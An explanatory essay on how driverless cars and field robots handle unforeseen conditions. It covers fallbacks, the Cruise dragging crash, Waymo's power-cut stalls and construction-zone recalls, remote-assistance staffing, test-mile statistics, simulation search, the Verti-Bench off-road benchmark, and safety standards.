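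The vehicle has to predict trouble to shift in time. Dantuluri and Pisu list states such as cruising, accelerating and failing, and estimate the probability of moving from each state to every other, given the snow and obstacles. They multiply these probabilities repeatedly to get the chance of being in each state several steps later. With heavy snow and obstacles everywhere, the vehicle had a 98% chance of having failed after five steps, equivalent to a 54% chance of failure at each step. In simulation, the vehicle reached its goal in clear weather and failed in heavy snow, as predicted, but two scenarios are weak evidence.

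The simulated vehicle also had three backup planners to try in turn if the first found no path. They would help if the first planner had missed a route, but probably not if snow had hidden an obstacle from all four. Dantuluri and Pisu did not design a complete reduced domain, which may be the hardest part. Designers would have to state beforehand what the vehicle can still do safely after a loss they may not have foreseen.

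### The Cruise crash

A fallback can itself cause harm. On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too. It had not detected her underneath, so when it then tried to pull over, it dragged her about 20 feet. It stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* draws on published reports by two outside firms, Quinn Emanuel and Exponent, and attributes the dragging to the robotaxi's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software did not recognise that the other car was about to hit a pedestrian in the next lane, and it lost track of her after that impact. When the robotaxi began to pull over, the software no longer took into account that the vehicle had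 just run over what was presumably a person. Uber's software had similarly discarded the earlier positions of the woman in Tempe.

Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions because it clears the lane. After a collision with a person, a car should move only if there is much better evidence that moving is safe. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone is under the car, moving is better only if waiting would do at least a twentieth as much harm as dragging them, and blocking a lane for a minute will rarely do that much.

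*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that Cruise could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by having the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved. This would probably have worked, because Cruise's remote assistance staff apparently knew about the dragging almost immediately and could presumably have seen that the car should stay where it was. The company's crisis team did not work out what had happened until early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer the information, and many of its leaders lost their jobs.

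### Places where a robot should not stop

Standing still is the wrong fallback on a railway, although it would have been right for the Cruise car. On November 17, 2026, a Waymo car became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego while the warning lights flashed and the gates were down. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, the car reversed through a lowered gate and damaged it. There were no reports of a train hitting the car. The entry relies on press reports and gives no cause.

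Breaking a gate does much less harm than a collision with a train, so a rule against hitting barriers should rank below a rule against standing on tracks. This ranking only helps if the car recognises that it is on tracks. The Tesla that drove through bollards in Austin also broke through a barrier in much the same way, but no train was coming.

During a wildfire, a driverless taxi that stops on an evacuation route may trap its passengers and everyone behind it. In a war, a robot is easier to hit when it is stationary. If it is designed to stop whenever it loses its radio link, an enemy can halt it by jamming the signal.

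Engineers can reduce these risks by marking rail crossings, tunnels and fire station exits on the map as places where the robot must not stop. The robot also needs some way to detect that its stopping place has become dangerous, because hazards such as fires can start after the map is made.

### Help from a distance

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the robot or confirms its plan, but the robot still drives. Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer questions from its cars, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Other operators rely on remote staff to varying degrees. Some remote systems also let a person control the vehicle directly.

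Direct control is very sensitive to delay. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the person takes 1 second to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a car at 10 metres per second travels 14 metres before the command reaches it. A remote assistant who needs a minute to understand an unfamiliar scene cannot prevent an imminent collision. The robot therefore has to be safe while it waits for help, which usually means stopping. As a result, remote assistance works badly wherever stopping is dangerous.

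The remote helper can also be wrong, like the agent who wrongly told a Waymo car that the school bus in front of it had no active signals. If the connection fails, the robot needs a fallback that works without help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. At its peak it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

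Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation before they cross. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger one, so many cars asked at once that requests backed up, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

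The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could evidently handle the basic situation. Waymo did not give the number of stalled cars alongside this count, so it tells us less about how often they failed.

Poor connections may also have caused delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo's account attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention the networks, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Extra staff could reduce a backlog but could not help a car that has no connection.

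Stanford CIS observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent clears the car at the back of such a queue, it still cannot move until the car in front does, so staff may need to treat the cars as a group.

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This seems fair, because it was reasonable for each car to request help, and the trouble came from so many requests at the same time.

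### Why requests arrive together

The number of assistants who are busy at any moment is, on average,

*busy assistants* = *N* × *s* / *T*

where *N* is the number of cars, *s* is how long each request takes and *T* is the time between requests from one car. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every 5 hours. They keep about 3 people busy. If the requests are independent, a team of 10 is almost always enough, because more than 10 cars would need help at once less than 0.1% of the time.

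If a power cut makes every car request help every 5 minutes, the same fleet needs 200 people, and the team of 10 quickly falls behind. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but only when about 950 of the 1,000 cars are stopped. Each car then waits about an hour and a half for an answer and drives for 5 minutes before requesting help again.

The calculation for an ordinary day assumes that requests for help are independent. For example, one car's difficulty with a parked lorry doesn't make another car more likely to need help. A power cut, storm or earthquake affects all the cars in a city at once, and because they run the same software, they tend to have trouble with the same situations. A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days will therefore have far too few people when conditions are least familiar.

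Keeping 200 people ready for a rare event would be expensive, so the company could instead take cars off the road. A team of 10 can support about 50 cars if each car sends a request every five minutes. Waymo did something like this during the power cut, when it paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The cars could also request fewer confirmations. Waymo said it was giving its whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively. This would in effect replace thousands of separate confirmations and should greatly reduce the backlog in another power cut, but it may also remove a human check at a junction where someone would have noticed a mistake.

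This remedy addresses power cuts, but the next emergency may cause different problems. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should require a company that mishandles a blackout to prove it would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could damage the roads and cut off both power and the phone network, so the cars would need more remote help but be unable to request it. Waymo would also struggle to tell them to pull over, because that instruction needs a connection.

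## What testing can show before deployment

Developers can test a robot only in situations that they choose or that come up by chance. They can't choose conditions they haven't foreseen, so they have to test for them indirectly. They can drive the robot far enough to encounter some unforeseen conditions by chance, search for failures in simulation, or test how the robot copes with effects that many unforeseen conditions would have in common.

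### A test without failures

Suppose a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its chance of failing in each trial is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on a robot's failure rate is about 1%. A robot that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure.

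Fatal crashes are so rare that the same calculation requires enormous distances. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked this out in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and there could be no deaths in that time. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

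Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles without a human driver, but most of those miles came after deployment, so they could not have been used to justify it. Injury crashes are easier to test for than fatal ones because they are much more common. The human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without one would be good evidence that a system has a lower rate.

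Fleets of farm machines are usually much smaller. If ten driverless tractors each work 1,000 hours in a season without injuring anyone, the upper bound on their injury rate is about one every 3,300 hours. Showing that they injure someone less than once every 100,000 hours would take 30 such seasons.

For a rare condition, *n* is the number of times the robot met that condition, however far it drove. Suppose a car meets deep water on a fast road once every 5 million miles. In 275 million miles it would meet it about 55 times, and even if it coped every time, its chance of failing could still be about 5% per encounter. If the condition never occurred in testing, *n* is zero and the testing puts no upper bound on the chance of failure.

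### Updates and new places

The calculation also holds only if the robot and its surroundings stay the same. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would have to run one version of the software for more than 13 months to cover 275 million miles. Waymo changed the software for recall repairs alone in November 2025, June 2026 and November 2026.

Developers need not discard all their earlier evidence after each update, since a new rule for the horn is unlikely to affect the brakes. But they need a reason to think that a change is harmless elsewhere, which can be hard to establish. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared when a new prediction method changed the inputs to existing features. Rerunning old scenarios on each new version can catch faults that return, but a new fault may appear in a scenario the developers never recorded.

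Moving a robot to a new place changes the mix of conditions it encounters. A million miles without incident on dry streets provide almost no evidence of how it will behave in snow. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* (Osborne and Hawkins) gives the general principle that safety can be demonstrated only in a defined context. For a robot in an open environment, defining that context completely may be intractable.

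### Scenarios and deliberate searches

Developers cannot wait for every rare event to happen, so they simulate many of them. In the PEGASUS project, as Felske and colleagues describe it, engineers derive scenarios from traffic recordings and expert knowledge, set criteria for good behaviour, and store both in a database. They run the scenarios in simulation first, then on proving grounds and finally in real traffic, and compare the results with the safety claims they want to make.

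The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with five possible values each, such as five depths of water and five kinds of road, give almost 10 million combinations. At one minute per run, a single computer would need more than 18 years to simulate them all. Developers can instead cover every pair of values in a few dozen well-chosen runs. Those runs would have included deep water on a fast road, the combination in San Antonio, if someone had listed both values. They could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

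Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. If 1 scenario in 100,000 causes a crash, 10,000 random runs have only about a 10% chance of including one. A directed search looks for crashes by varying the runs that came closest to one. Suppose a simulated pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The search software records how close the car comes to the pedestrian in each run, then makes small changes to the runs with the nearest misses until the car hits the pedestrian or no change brings them closer.

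A search like this finds failures but does not directly show how often they would happen, because it deliberately picks unlikely scenarios. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each failure:

*failure rate* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *fail*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of runs, *fail* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *p* is how often scenario *x* occurs in reality, and *q* is how often the search picks it. If the search picks icy bends 100 times as often as they occur, each failure on an icy bend counts as a hundredth of a failure. The correction depends on *p*, which is usually a guess for conditions nobody has recorded. The search also covers only conditions the simulator can represent, so it can't find failures caused by floodwater if the simulator has none.

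### An off-road benchmark

Off-road vehicles are harder to compare because each research group tends to test its own robot on its own terrain. *Verti-Bench* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared simulation with 100 rugged environments and 1,000 navigation tasks. The shape of the ground is based on scans of real rocks and boulders. Each patch of ground has its own physical properties, and snow, mud and sand deform under the wheels according to a version of Bekker's soil model. A vehicle succeeds if, in less than a minute, it gets within 10 metres of a goal that is 120 metres from the start.

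Verti-Bench tested ten existing systems, none of which had been trained in it, so the benchmark also measures how well the learned ones cope with unfamiliar ground. The table lists four of them. The last column gives the results of a check with a one-tenth-scale robot on a course of rocks, foam, grass and wood.

| System | Succeeded | Got stuck | Rolled over | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNT, a planner with a learned model of the vehicle | 57.4% | 25.1% | 17.5% | 10 of 10 |
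| PID, a simple steering rule that ignores the terrain | 48.8% | 36.5% | 14.7% | 8 of 10 |
| ACL, a learned policy with automatically graded training | 36.6% | 48.0% | 15.4% | 5 of 10 |
| RL, a learned policy with basic training | 10.0% | 75.7% | 14.3% | Not tested |

The best of the ten systems succeeded in 58.4% of tasks, a negligible difference from TNT. PID, which steers towards a point 10 metres ahead on a given route at 3 metres per second, came third and still beat every end-to-end learned policy. On soft ground, the best systems succeeded only about 40% of the time, and the end-to-end policies less than 10%.

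This is fairly good evidence that those particular policies transfer badly, but weaker evidence about learned policies in general, since a developer would normally train a policy on terrain more like the terrain where it will work.

The three systems ranked in the same order on the real robot as in simulation, which is encouraging, but ten runs each are too few to tell whether TNT and PID differ. Success rates were much higher on the real course than in simulation, so a Verti-Bench score is not a reliable estimate of the chance of success on an actual hillside.

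Verti-Bench leaves out several things that matter for safety. It gives every system a perfect map of the ground and the vehicle's exact position, so no robot fails because it mistook mud for firm soil. It includes boulders and trees as obstacles but no people, and a run can count as a success even if the vehicle hits a boulder or tree. It also runs at roughly real-time speed, so simulating 275 million miles at 25 mph would take one computer about 1,250 years. Even then, the result would describe only how the vehicle performs on simulated ground.

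### Testing effects instead of causes

Developers can sometimes test for a problem without anticipating its cause. In an example from Osborne and Hawkins, it may not matter whether water comes from rain or a spillage, but it can matter that the floor is slippery or the camera lens is wet. Testing the robot on a slippery floor therefore covers some causes of slipperiness that nobody listed.

Engineers can test many faults by causing them deliberately. They can cover a lens, cut the radio link, add a false reading to a wheel sensor or halve the braking force, and check that the robot reaches a safe state each time. A camera can lose its view in very many ways, but the robot may need the same response to most of them.

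This seems to me the most promising kind of test for unforeseen conditions,

 but it works only for effects that someone thought to imitate. It would not have exposed Waymo's school-bus fault, in which every sensor worked and the car saw the bus.

### Safety cases

Developers combine all this evidence into a structured argument called a safety case. According to Hodge and colleagues, the safety case must be approved before deployment and maintained for as long as the system operates.

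For a driverless tractor, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for tilling mapped fields in daylight. That would rest on narrower claims that the tractor stays inside the field, that it detects a person in time to stop, and that its brakes work on the steepest slope. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as detection tests with people kneeling in the crop. Hodge and colleagues also want independent testers to verify each learned component on data that its developers did not use to train it.

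Writing down the safety argument makes its assumptions easier to challenge. A reviewer might notice that all the detection tests used dry fields, or that nobody had tested a person lying under a trailer. The safety case can still be wrong if the developer and the reviewer both overlook a condition, so Hodge and colleagues want the robot to keep checking its safety requirements during operation and to log any violation that would invalidate the case.

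The main standards differ in how they handle the unexpected. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition came out in 2023, requires a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence that the product is safe, but sets no number of test miles. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to address, and calls for them to track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case's claims still hold in use. For example, a taxi company could count how often its cars enter a closed lane. If the count exceeds the number assumed in the safety case, the company has to revise the argument or the car.

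The 2024 edition of ISO 18497, which covers farm machines, has four parts, on design principles, obstacle protection, autonomous operating zones, and verification. Felske and colleagues note that the standard deliberately avoids the six automation levels used for cars and describes automation by functions and modes. Obstacle protection and operating zones can guard against hazards nobody has identified, but they help less with soft ground.

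The ISO 17757 standard for mining and earthmoving machines (second edition, 2019) covers the machine together with the systems and infrastructure around it. This suits a mine, where the owner controls who enters. A robotaxi company cannot assume the same control over a freeway, where a road crew can close a lane overnight.

### Waymo's construction zones

Road closures were a well-known hazard by the time Waymo's cars began driving into them, so they test how well a company can find and fix a fault, not whether it can foresee one. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it offered public rides there in November 2025.

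| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past ramp-closure signs | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles |
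| October 1 to November 6 | Eight entries into closed lanes | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three more entries | Paused freeway rides nationwide, then recalled 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo said in its June recall report to NHTSA that the cars had failed to recognise construction zones, had put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the zones, or both. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars said the trouble began near a merge where all the lanes were coming together (The Washington Times, 2026).

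The remedy addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down if it might already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to give remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. The design was sensible because the two operational changes limit the harm even if recognition fails. Waymo began installing the software on June 16, returned to freeways on June 25 and finished updating every affected car by June 29.

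The eight entries in the autumn came after that remedy. According to the second recall report, which Wilkins quotes, the November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". That wording suggests the update mainly kept cars away from closures. Three days after the update, three cars drove into lanes that a crew had coned off.

The update probably did not prevent those last entries, which seem to have happened after it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the entry of three cars near Burlingame to November 5, the day before the update. The recall report gives November 9, which fits better with KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which on November 17 placed the Burlingame entry in the previous week.

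Starting November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents, and also the car that tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo filed its second recall for closed lanes on November 19, along with the one for hand signals. As of November 30 it had no final remedy, according to Rivers, and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

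### Does patching converge?

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and described the recalls as standard steps in refining its driving system. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries and pointed to its low overall crash rate. The DMV sees the entries as a pattern that earlier repairs did not stop. It will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

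Whether repeated repairs eventually make a robot safe depends largely on how its faults are distributed. If fault *i* causes a failure at rate *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> per mile, and engineers repair each fault perfectly the first time it appears, the expected failure rate after *t* miles is

*R*(*t*) = Σ *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> *e*<sup>−*λ*<sub>*i*</sub>*t*</sup>

Two fleets that both start with 10 failures per million miles can improve at very different rates, even if both companies repair every fault they find. If a fleet has 10 faults that each appear once per million miles, its failure rate falls to about 0.07 per million miles after 5 million miles. If it has 1,000 faults that each appear once per 100 million miles, the rate falls only to 9.5 over the same distance. In practice, failure rates fall more slowly because some repairs don't work and some introduce new faults.

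Closed lanes could resemble the second case more than they appear to. Crews place cones differently at every site, and a car might miss a sign, or fail at a gap between cones or a confusing merge. The move from ramp signs in April to cones in May fits this. Alternatively, the June repair may not have worked very well.

There were 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, which is no obvious improvement. But the counts alone can't show whether the cars improved, because the cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. As with the school buses, the counts also leave out how often the cars responded correctly.

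The entries also came in clusters of five, seven and three on single days. This suggests that they were not "isolated" in the sense of being unrelated, and that one badly understood closure can mislead every car that reaches it.

The lack of injuries in 11 entries is only mildly reassuring, because the exact form of the bound allows a chance of injury as high as 24% per entry. The people at risk are road workers on foot who rely on the cones to keep traffic out, so the DMV had good reason not to wait for an injury.

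The same arithmetic gives the time needed to confirm a repair. Eight entries in 37 days is one every 4.6 days. Waymo would need about two weeks of normal freeway service without an entry to show that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 weeks to show that it had fallen tenfold. Both periods assume that entries are independent, and would be longer if entries cluster. In June, Waymo returned to freeways nine days after it started installing the remedy, so it must have relied mainly on other evidence, such as simulation and closed-course tests.

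The company cannot run those weeks of driverless service in California while the order stands, but it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If its cars pass 300 real closures without a specialist having to intervene, the failure rate is probably below 1% per closure. If the full fleet would pass 1,000 closures a month, that rate could still mean up to ten cars entering closures each month. Lowering that limit to one a month would take about 3,000 closures with no interventions and no changes to the software.
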